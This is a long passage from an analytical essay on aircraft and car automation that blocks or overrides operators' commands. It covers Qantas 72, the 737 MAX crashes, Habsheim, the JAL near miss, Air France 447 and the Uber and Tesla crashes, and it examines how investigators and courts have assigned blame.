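On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth, in fine weather, when the nose suddenly dropped. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds, and most people without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and again the sidestick had no effect for at least two seconds.

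The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the dives, in *In-flight upset* (2011), to the way the computers checked their data:

1. Three units each sent the flight-control computers a value for the angle of attack. Normally the computers compared all three and used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second value suddenly departed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
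3. That dealt with a single false reading, or spike. But if another spike from the same unit came 1.2 seconds after the first, the check could not handle it and false data could get through.
4. On this flight one unit was sending spikes of more than 50 degrees. The computers reacted as they would to an imminent stall, by commanding the nose down.

The protection took the aircraft from level flight into a dive that nobody had commanded, and briefly prevented the captain from stopping it.

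The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. Its findings concerned the design of the check and the failure of the data unit, and it listed "contributing safety factors" instead of causes. Airbus redesigned the check so that bad data from one unit could no longer have this effect.

The faulty unit began sending bad data two minutes before the first dive. In that time the autopilot disconnected and the crew got a stream of messages, along with contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls. The pilots had a switch for turning off the unit's air data, but no fault light or procedure prompted them to use it.

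That December another Qantas A330 had the same kind of failure. The ATSB reported that the crew, following a new procedure, shut off the air data 28 seconds after the trouble started, and the aircraft did not dive. If the October crew had been given the same instructions and acted as fast, they would have shut off the data more than a minute and a half before the first dive. The December crew had no more authority than the October crew, but the new procedure told them which switch to use.

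The October accident was tolerable by certification standards. The ATSB classed its effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and one such event in more than 28 million flight hours was within the permitted rate. Regulators thus accept a low rate of such wrong interventions in advance. But nobody had knowingly accepted this particular risk, because none of the reviews and tests in the early 1990s had found the flaw.

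### US Airways 1549: a limit on a crew that succeeded

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 shortly after it left New York's LaGuardia airport. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

In the last 150 feet the aircraft was slow enough to activate its stall protection. Sullenberger pulled the stick back as he neared the water and held it fully back over the last 50 feet, trying to raise the nose and soften the impact. The protection includes features that can weaken a pilot's pitch commands, and these kept the aircraft from reaching the highest angle of attack that normal law otherwise allows.

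The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described this in its 2010 report but did not treat it as a fault. It wrote that the aircraft had performed as well as it could at that moment, and that the protection had let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. The board named the bird strike as the probable cause. It listed several factors that contributed to the damage to the rear of the aircraft, including the captain's difficulty in maintaining speed, which it attributed to his workload and to a lack of ditching training across the industry. It praised the crew's decisions and teamwork.

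In the Bilbao case, by contrast, the Spanish investigators identified the protection as the cause. Knowing the outcome may have influenced both judgements, but the flights also differed. The Hudson flight had almost no thrust and little speed to spare, so a stall was a serious danger. At Bilbao the engines were working, and the wing's angle of attack was still below the stall-protection threshold.

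The NTSB also took an unusual approach to the captain's speed: it recorded that he flew slower than he intended and explained why, but did not name him as the cause of the damage. Investigators can do this for any crew, but it is easier when everyone survives.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor was giving a false angle of attack.

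The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack they added lift that made the control column easier to pull, just where certification rules require it to get heavier. Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing described its purpose as improving the aircraft's handling, not preventing stalls. For a pilot trying to raise the nose, though, it acted like protective automation:

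1. MCAS could operate only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.
2. It took its angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors and did not compare them.
3. If that reading was too high, it moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
4. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control column. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

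On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted a nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but this did not work against MCAS. Pilots had a complete override, a pair of switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

Boeing relied on pilots to use these controls. It assumed they would treat an unwanted MCAS movement like any other runaway stabilizer, an emergency they had trained for, and respond within about four seconds. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested the stabilizer movement on its own, although a failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the column and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. In 2020 the US House transportation committee disclosed that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

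MCAS on the MAX met the three conditions under which Woods and Sarter expected automation to surprise its users most. It acted without an immediately preceding instruction, pilots did not know how it worked, and it gave them little feedback. Woods and Sarter also warned that dealing with automation takes the most effort when a crew has the least capacity to spare. A reaction-time assumption based on testing one symptom in isolation does not account for that effort.

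#### Lion Air 610

The first aircraft, flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On 28 October 2018, the evening before the crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew, with the help of an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, cut power to the stabilizer and landed safely. They did not fully report what happened, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

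On the day of the crash, the captain used the trim switches to counter MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Neither crew's manuals mentioned MCAS, because Boeing had left it out with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in October 2019. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information, the badly calibrated replacement sensor and the incomplete report from the previous flight. The last factor was that the accident crew had not managed the alerts and the workload effectively. The investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses the pilots had already shown in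 training.

#### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Before the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the failure and directed pilots to the runaway-stabilizer procedure. The left sensor failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew cut power to the stabilizer, as the procedure required. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The power later came back on, apparently because the crew wanted to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

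Ethiopia's investigators concluded in December 2022 that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which had acted on false sensor data. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, took part in the investigation and published comments on the report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but wanted the crew's handling of trim and thrust included too. It said the crew could have recovered by using the existing procedures correctly. The BEA thought the report said too little about the crew's performance and coordination, especially just before MCAS first acted. The NTSB also disagreed with the Ethiopian finding that an electrical fault had caused the sensor to fail, and attributed the failure to a collision, probably with a bird.

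The main parties all had some stake in the findings. The NTSB represented the country that designed and built the aircraft, and the Ethiopian investigators worked for the government that owned the airline.

The American and French case for including the crew is sound under ICAO's definition, because better control of speed and trim would have made the crash less likely and future pilots can learn from that. But Boeing's safety case depended on pilots to back up a single sensor. If ordinary, qualified crews could not do that reliably amid all the other alerts, their difficulties are evidence that the safety case was wrong, as well as evidence about the crews. The Indonesian list is the best of the three on this point because it includes both the pilots' shortcomings and the assumption that pilots would cope.

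The flight from Bali shows that recovery was possible, and it is sometimes cited as evidence that a competent crew could have managed. But that crew had a third person watching in the cockpit, so we cannot infer from it how often two pilots alone would succeed.

#### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA officials who decided what training 737 MAX pilots needed. The department agreed to defer prosecution in return for just over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and less than a tenth of it a criminal penalty.

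Later that year prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. They alleged that he hid from the FAA that MCAS could now operate at low speeds, and that the agency therefore left MCAS out of the documents used as the basis for pilot manuals and training. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Prosecutors charged no other individual over the crashes.

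The case against the company lasted much longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly because he objected to its process for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that Boeing would avoid prosecution by paying or investing more than $1.1 billion, including about $445 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, although he criticized the agreement and many of the families had opposed it.

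Investigators in two countries put MCAS at the centre of their explanations, but no court convicted anyone of a crime over how it came to be on the aircraft. Prosecutors must show that a person knowingly did wrong, or that a company is answerable for someone who did. They may be unable to show either when many people worked from the same unsafe assumption.

### Overrides, knowledge and the placing of cause

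| Case | Could the crew override the system? | What did they know about it? | Where did investigators place the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1993 | No | Wrongly believed that both sets of wheels were down | Crew's decisions, with design and manuals as influences |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Not during the dives; they could have switched off the faulty data earlier | Nobody had found the flaw | Design of the data check and a faulty unit |
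| US Airways 1549, 2009 | Not in the seconds available | Stall protection was a standard feature | Bird strike |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Yes | MCAS was missing from their manuals | Nine factors, covering design, maintenance and crew |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Yes, but the hand wheel was too hard to turn at high speed | Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines after the first crash | MCAS and false sensor data; the US and French bodies wanted more on the crew |

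Investigators officially attributed the Warsaw accident to the Lufthansa crew, but nobody faulted the Qantas crew for the dive. Neither crew could override the automation, so the explanations did not match the crews' authority. The Lufthansa pilots had made choices on the approach that a reviewer could question, while the Qantas pilots had been flying straight and level in good weather before the dive.

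An override seems to give investigators more to dispute about the crew's actions. The MAX had one, so investigators had to ask why the pilots had not used it sooner, or why it had not worked. Boeing and the FAA published the procedure after the Lion Air crash. This gave the Ethiopian crew useful information, but it also let people judge them by a standard that nobody could have applied to the Lion Air crew. Five cases from different countries and decades cannot establish a rule, particularly because the investigators followed different conventions about naming causes.

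### What accident reports leave out

Investigators open a case because something went badly wrong, so their reports cannot show how often a protection helps. If a protection stops a pilot from pulling too hard and the flight continues safely, usually nobody writes a report. The Hudson landing is an exception only because a bird strike had already caused an accident. The ATSB could compare one harmful dive with more than 28 million flight hours, but it had no count of the stalls that the same software had prevented. Without that count, nobody can use these cases to calculate whether a protection is worth having.

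Harmless failures also tend to disappear from the record. Woods and Sarter found that breakdowns between crews and automation were easy to observe in simulators and happened occasionally in service, usually with no serious consequences. Pilots' skill makes up for many design faults, which hides them from the designers. The unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006. Mechanics tested it, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. The manufacturers told the ATSB that they would probably never hear of such an event if a ground test found no fault.

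Accident reports overstate how often protections do harm compared with how often they help, because they leave out the cases where a protection prevented an accident. They also understate how often protections go wrong, because they leave out most near misses. And they contain very little about operators who dealt with a protection that wrongly blocked their action and were never asked to explain themselves.

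## How courts have assigned blame

Courts decide who was at fault, a task that ICAO's rules keep away from accident investigators. After an accident, courts usually ask whether somebody was negligent. To find negligence, a court must establish that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have, and thereby caused the harm. Most courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm of that kind.

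Authority and ability affect how a court applies this list, though neither is on it. An operator who could not have acted otherwise has not breached a duty. If the machine would have ignored the right command, failing to give it did not cause the harm. But a court can still find negligence at an earlier moment, when the operator had a choice.

In a civil case, where victims sue for compensation, a judge or jury can often divide responsibility among several parties by percentage. A criminal court requires stronger proof and can only convict or acquit each defendant. It can try only those whom prosecutors charge, and in some countries prosecutors cannot charge a company with manslaughter or negligent injury.

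### Habsheim, 1988

On 26 June 1988, an Air France A320 with 136 people on board made a low, slow pass at an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France. Air France had received the aircraft three days earlier. It failed to climb away and sank into the forest beyond the runway. Everyone survived the impact, but three passengers died in the fire.

The captain, Michel Asseline, headed the airline's A320 training. He planned to fly at 100 feet and at the highest angle of attack that the stall protection allowed, to show that the computers would keep the aircraft flying. He also planned to switch off the function that automatically applies full power at such angles. The crew expected to follow the paved runway, but found the crowd lined up along a shorter grass strip with trees at its end. The aircraft came down to about 30 feet with its engines idling. The crew selected full power roughly five seconds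 before the aircraft hit the trees, and the engines needed about that long to speed up.

Asseline also pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not climb. The stall protection limited the angle of attack to 17.5 degrees, even with the stick fully back. He maintained that both the engines and the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down) had not followed his commands. Albright's *Case Study Air France 296*, a pilot's analysis of the crash, cites a television documentary that found support for this in the flight data, which showed the elevators moving nose-down while he was pulling back. The lead investigator answered that, even if this was true, the computers had prevented a stall and landed the aircraft in the trees, which explained why so few people died. Others claimed that somebody had tampered with the flight recorders, and Airbus published a detailed rebuttal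 of claims about the recorders.

In findings reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, the French commission attributed the crash to the very low height, the very slow speed, the idling engines and the late application of power. In 1997 a court convicted five people of involuntary manslaughter: Asseline, his first officer, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club that had sponsored the show. Asseline received six months in jail, and Aviation Week's *Pilot to Appeal Crash-Related Sentence* reported that he planned to appeal. He lost, and the appeal court raised his sentence to ten months.

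The dispute over the elevators probably matters less to Asseline's guilt than he hoped. By the time he pulled back, the aircraft was flying slowly at treetop height, near its maximum angle of attack, and its engines had not yet recovered. Blocking his command may well have been correct, which it was not at Bilbao. A court could hold him negligent for his earlier choices, which let the aircraft get so low and slow and which the protection did not prevent. Albright, who had flown display flights in a Boeing 747, found it hard to believe that a pilot could mistake 30 feet for 100, but concluded that the captain and the aircraft were both to blame.

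The court also looked beyond the pilots. Air France had approved the pass, and according to Albright its rule book allowed such displays at 100 feet, although French regulations set a minimum of 170. But neither Air France nor Airbus could have been prosecuted as a company, because France did not introduce criminal liability for companies until 1994.

### The Japan Airlines near miss, 2001

At Habsheim, the conflict was between the captain and the machine. Over Japan on 31 January 2001, a captain received contradictory instructions from a machine and a person on the ground.

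Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 of the same airline, was cruising at 37,000 feet on a crossing path. A trainee controller, Hideki Hachitani, was handling both flights under the supervision of Yasuko Momii, and both controllers had forgotten about flight 958. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that calculates whether they are likely to collide and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS does not move the controls, so it can advise a crew but cannot block their actions.

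| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:54:15 | A conflict alert appears on the controllers' radar screen |
| 15:54:27 | Hachitani means to tell flight 958 to descend, but says "907"; flight 907 repeats the instruction with its own number, and neither controller notices |
| 15:54:34 | TCAS tells flight 958 to descend, and its captain does |
| 15:54:35 | TCAS tells flight 907 to climb, but its captain keeps descending |
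| 15:55:06 | Flight 907's captain dives to avoid a collision |
| 15:55:11 | Flight 907 passes just beneath flight 958 |

In between, Momii took over the radio and told flight 957 to descend, but no such flight existed. The Supreme Court of Japan later put the gap between the aircraft at about 10 metres, a figure that probably came from the captain's report. Analysis of the recordings suggested a gap closer to 40 metres. The dive threw people and drinks carts against the cabin ceiling. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission counted 100 people injured, nine of them seriously, while the criminal case concerned 57 injured people.

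The captain had no clear rule to follow. Japanese law made controllers' instructions binding. A government circular excused pilots who left their assigned altitude because of a TCAS advisory, but did not establish whether the advisory or the controller's instruction took priority. The airline instructed captains in its manual to follow an advisory immediately unless they judged it dangerous to do so.

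The 747's pilot gave six reasons for continuing down. He could see the other aircraft. His own was already starting to descend. He had throttled back, so the engines would need time to deliver the power for a climb. Raising the nose in thin air without that power might cause a stall. He assumed that the controller was using the descent to separate the two aircraft. He did not know whether the DC-10 had a working TCAS. The 747 could have climbed without stalling, but nobody had given crews enough information about its performance for him to know that.

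In 2003, police accused the captain and two controllers of negligence, the captain because he had not followed TCAS, according to Mainichi Shimbun's *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss* (2003). Prosecutors indicted only the controllers and dropped the case against the captain for lack of evidence, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an article on the legal process from the aviation-safety site SKYbrary.

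#### Three courts and one set of facts

Nobody seriously disputed the facts, but the courts disagreed about whether the slip was dangerous in itself, whether the controllers could have foreseen what followed, and whether the captain's decision broke the causal link. *日本航空機ニアミス事故と刑事司法* ("The Japan Airlines near miss and criminal justice"; Suzuki, 2012) compares the courts' reasoning.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers in March 2006. It reasoned that if both crews had followed the controllers' instructions, flight 907 would have descended, flight 958 would have stayed level, and they would have passed 1,000 feet apart. The rules required 2,000 feet at that altitude, but 1,000 feet was already the standard at lower altitudes, Japan adopted it for high altitudes in 2005, and three captains testified that it felt safe. The court therefore considered the slip improper but not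 dangerous enough to be a crime. The danger came from the advisories, which did not appear on the controllers' screens, so the controllers could learn of one only if a pilot reported it by radio.

The Tokyo High Court reversed this in April 2008. It dismissed as empty theory the idea that flight 958 would have stayed level in such an emergency. It held that the controllers knew what TCAS did and that such aircraft carried it, so they should have expected its advice to match the correct instruction, which was for flight 958 to descend. It also held that they had no firm grounds for trusting flight 907's captain to obey TCAS rather than the controllers. The court sentenced Hachitani to a year in prison and Momii to 18 months, both suspended for three years.

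In a 2008 statement on the verdict, *ニアミス事故控訴審判決に対する見解と今後の活動*, Japan's aviation safety liaison council (航空安全推進連絡会議) objected that TCAS works entirely independently of controllers. The council wrote that no expert could understand how controllers were supposed to foresee the advisories when even the pilots could not.

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one in October 2010. The majority held that, given the two aircraft's positions, flight 958 was likely to receive a descent advisory, so instructing flight 907 to descend at the same time was highly dangerous. It also held that the captain's decision did not break the causal link, because the controller's instruction had strongly influenced it and, with no clear rule on priority, his conduct was not abnormal.

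Judge Ryuko Sakurai dissented. She argued that the controllers had only a general idea of how TCAS worked and no information about the advisories it was giving either crew. Even if they could foresee that advisories would come, they could not be expected to foresee that a captain would disobey one, because doing so is extremely dangerous. The captain had also testified that the decision to keep descending was his own. He based it partly on a false belief about the aircraft's performance, which he held because others had failed to inform him.

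The majority's reasoning requires controllers to foresee that one crew would obey TCAS and the other would not. Only one crew had a contrary instruction from the ground, which makes this requirement less odd. But the controllers did not know they had given that instruction, and they could foresee its consequences only by first noticing the slip. The finding about TCAS therefore adds little to the simpler charge that they should have said the right number and listened to the reply.

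The commission had listed eleven contributing factors, including that the conflict alert came two and a half minutes late because the software did not allow for turns, and that Momii had received no instruction in how to supervise a trainee. The majority accepted that the lack of a priority rule and of performance data had contributed to the near miss. In its view, these omissions meant only that the two controllers should not bear all of the responsibility, and had no bearing on whether they were guilty. A civil court could have accounted for the shared responsibility by assigning percentages of fault, but this court could do so only in the sentence. Any conviction cost the controllers their jobs, because public-service rules required their dismissal, according to FlightGlobal.

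Suzuki argued that courts looking for an individual to blame tend to settle on someone close to the harm who made an easily understood mistake. Saying the wrong flight number fits that description. Proving a case against the people who developed TCAS or wrote the manuals would have been very difficult. Japan's penal code does not allow prosecutors to charge a company with negligent injury. In January 2012, a court acquitted a former railway president whom they had charged over a derailment. Suzuki also pointed out that the two aircraft would probably have been safer if the controller had been asleep, because both crews would then have followed TCAS.

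#### Objections and a new rule

ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction* carries a joint protest from the international federations of pilots and controllers and the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. They appealed to "just culture", the principle that front-line staff should not face punishment for acts in keeping with their training and experience unless they were grossly negligent or wilfully broke rules. They argued that prosecution would make people afraid to speak openly to investigators. After the Supreme Court ruling, the controllers' federation added that courts should not use information from accident investigations as evidence in prosecutions. Suzuki could not establish how the courts had treated the commission's report.

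The Japan Times shared the worry about openness, but Judge Koji Miyakawa, who wrote a concurring opinion, did not. He thought the near miss would not have happened if the controllers had concentrated on their work, and that exempting such conduct from prosecution to help investigators would offend the public's common sense. Sakurai thought the question important and unsettled. The critics' joint statement gave no figures for reporting before and after such trials, but their prediction about how people will behave is plausible, because a controller who admits to a slip may be supplying the evidence for a charge.

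At the time of the near miss, ICAO's procedures still left the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot. ICAO later changed them to direct pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Under its procedures for controllers, a controller is no longer responsible for separating an aircraft once its pilot leaves the assigned path to follow an advisory. These rules relieve controllers of responsibility when TCAS overrides their instructions, as Billings's premise requires when a human loses authority.

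The change also drew on a July 2002 collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, that killed 71 people. A Russian crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was commanding a climb. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers and staff of the air traffic control company Skyguide, which had left a single controller on duty that night with some of his equipment out of service.

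#### A captain on trial for an override

Japanese prosecutors had less success against a pilot they accused of overpowering his autopilot. In June 1997 a Japan Airlines MD-11 exceeded its maximum operating speed while descending towards Nagoya. According to the charge, set out in a judgment on the Courts of Japan website, the captain pulled the control column so hard that the autopilot disconnected and the nose pitched up sharply. The violent movements that followed injured 14 people, one of whom later died. Prosecutors argued that the captain should have disconnected the autopilot with its button and then raised the nose by hand.

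According to ALPA Japan, the pilots' association, his defence was that he had not pulled hard. The nose had begun to rise about two and a half seconds before the autopilot disconnected, and a sudden drop in the tailwind, the speed brakes or a brief electronic fault could have contributed. The court acquitted him. On aircraft such as the MD-11, where pilots override the autopilot by applying extra force to the controls, a deliberate override and an ordinary tug can leave much the same evidence.

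### Air France 447: authority without ability

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the usual stall protection.

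Pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed, stalled and fell about 38,000 feet. A stall warning sounded, but the system rejected its angle-of-attack data when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped during the deepest part of the stall. It could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

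This was the opposite of the situation at Bilbao, because nothing blocked the crew's commands. The computers had handed back authority that pilots of this aircraft seldom have, when the crew lacked reliable information and had little training in how to use that authority. In terms of the car engineers' rule, the crew's problem was the step from authority to ability.

#### From acquittal to conviction

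The case took almost 17 years to reach a conviction. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. That court ruled that the companies had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

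On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both. As the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) recorded in its key points on the judgment, each received the maximum fine of €225,000. In the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues*, a summary of the faults it found, it held four against Airbus:

- The cockpit's fault display did not explain where the trouble came from. A general message in the first seconds would have helped the crew to react correctly.
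- Airbus had not introduced its stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
- It rated the failure of the probes as "major" when it should have chosen the next category, "hazardous". The lower rating kept the European regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training, and prevented the grounding of the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines about the danger, although it had the means to do so.

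The court held two more against Air France:

- The airline had not properly trained its pilots for iced-up probes and the malfunctions that follow.
- It made too little use of its own crews' reports of such incidents in 2008 and 2009, and so did not pass on what other pilots needed to know.

The court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. It flatly rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash and had broken the causal chain. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quoted the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The published summary of faults is more limited than that quotation. The court could reject the claim that the pilots alone caused the crash and still accept the official investigators' finding that they flew badly.

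Both courts thought the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about what those mistakes had caused. The appeal court noted that, according to experts, the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet, so a correct response would have worked. It is harder to prove that better training would have led this crew to respond correctly at night and without reliable speed readings, and a court that insists on near-certainty can reasonably acquit. But that standard also makes it very difficult to convict any company for poor training, because the more confused a crew was, the more easily the company can argue that no training would have helped.

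Since 2000, French prosecutors have had to prove a deliberate breach of a safety rule or an especially serious fault to convict an individual who contributed to a death only indirectly, but ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company. The pilots could not be prosecuted because they had died in the crash.

Airbus (2026) replied that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutors' submissions, the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France pointed out that two earlier decisions had cleared it of criminal liability, and acknowledged that an appeal would prolong the proceedings for the families. Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews questions of law but does not retry the facts. The court could therefore still overturn the convictions, most obviously over whether indirect faults can satisfy the test of certain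 causation.

In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French airline pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed a ruling that the crash could not be attributed to isolated human error. The union has an interest in that conclusion, as the companies do in the opposite one. But its account of the judgment matches the court's list of six faults, five of which concern information, procedures or training that would have made the pilots better able to use their authority.

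### Drivers who could have acted

In two American road cases, the human operators were free to brake, but the companies had assigned them to watch a machine that usually works, a task people do badly.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test system. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before its own system could brake hard, because false alarms had been making the cars brake unnecessarily.

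Uber had accepted that its system would more often fail to intervene when needed, in exchange for fewer wrong interventions, and relied on the human operator to catch the failures. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The operator in the crash, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for much of the trip, and investigators concluded that a mobile phone had distracted her. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and cited Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

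Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The next year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. If she missed Herzberg because of the phone, she was careless. But Bainbridge had warned about such monitoring 35 years before the crash, so Uber had good reason to expect that some of its drivers would stop paying attention.

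A civil jury gave a more divided answer in Benavides v. Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he was reaching down for his dropped phone, the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

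McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had not done enough to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

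The Japanese criminal courts could not have given the jury's answer. The jury could hold that a driver who takes his eyes off the road is mostly to blame, and still make the manufacturer pay for designing a system around the assumption that he would keep watching. The percentages call for some caution because they are one jury's judgment after hearing about one terrible outcome, and no formula connects them to measures such as Douer and Meyer's.

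### Moving liability by statute

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of this question before any accident happens. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring the road. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

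A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle behaves. Regulators can fine it, demand changes or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information is a crime, for which senior managers can also be prosecuted. Victims do not have to wait for regulators to act, because under an earlier Act of 2018 the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

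The Act also covers how the car hands back control. The vehicle can issue a "transition demand", asking the user-in-charge to take over, and must give them a period to do so. The immunity ends when that period runs out. The person is thus meant to regain responsibility, authority and ability together, which the Air France crew did not. Whether this happens will depend on how long the period is and what the person was doing beforehand. Someone who has been reading for an hour may need much longer than the regulator allows.

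The immunity is narrow. It would not have covered McGee, because his system required him to stay attentive and the law would still treat him as the driver. It also would not cover a driver whose car wrongly refuses a lane change, because that person is still driving. Protective features of this kind are already common in ordinary cars. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to test it.

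### When courts look past the operator

Asseline is the only operator in these cases who said that protective automation had blocked his command, and he went to prison. One case proves little, especially since his own decisions had left few good ways for the computers to respond. But it fits how negligence works, because a wrongly blocked command can excuse what the operator did at that moment, while prosecutors look for an earlier mistake.

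Who can be charged or sued often affects who is blamed more than any theory of control does. The controllers stood trial alone partly because Japanese prosecutors could not charge an organisation. Prosecutors in Arizona could have charged Uber but chose not to. French courts tried two companies, and no pilot had survived to be charged. US prosecutors charged Boeing over the 737 MAX, but with fraud, not with causing deaths. Where victims can sue, as in Benavides, they have good reason to pursue the manufacturer because it has more money than the driver.

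Prior warnings seem to be the strongest evidence against a company. The Paris appeal court could point to a series of incidents with iced-up probes before the crash, and to what Airbus and Air France had failed to do about them. A court can treat such a failure as an ordinary breach of duty, supported by dates and documents. It is much harder to convict a designer for a flaw nobody had noticed, such as the gap in the data check on Qantas 72. A company that has been collecting reports for years often cannot claim, as an operator might, that nobody could have known.

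Operators have the opposite problem, because their mistakes are brief, recent and usually recorded. A wrong flight number is much easier to explain to a judge than the late conflict alert behind it. Sakurai's dissent came closest to correcting for this, since she asked what the controllers' equipment had shown them. Asking this is a practical way to bring ability into the law of negligence. It requires no new doctrine, only a strict reading of what a reasonable person "in the same position" could have known.

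The penalties are also unequal. Asseline got ten months in prison for a crash that killed three people, while Hachitani and Momii lost their careers over an incident that killed nobody. The Japan Times described them as the first air traffic controllers to bear criminal responsibility for a near collision. Airbus and Air France were convicted over 228 deaths and fined €225,000 each.

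## Experiments with systems that block commands

Experimenters can stage the same emergency many times, with and without a block, and count the crashes, whereas courts have to estimate what would have happened if an operator or a machine had acted differently. Most experimenters have used driving simulators, where a mistaken block hurts nobody. The best evidence on mistaken blocks comes from a hospital trial in Philadelphia, in which a computer blocked real prescriptions.

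### Dangerous lane changes

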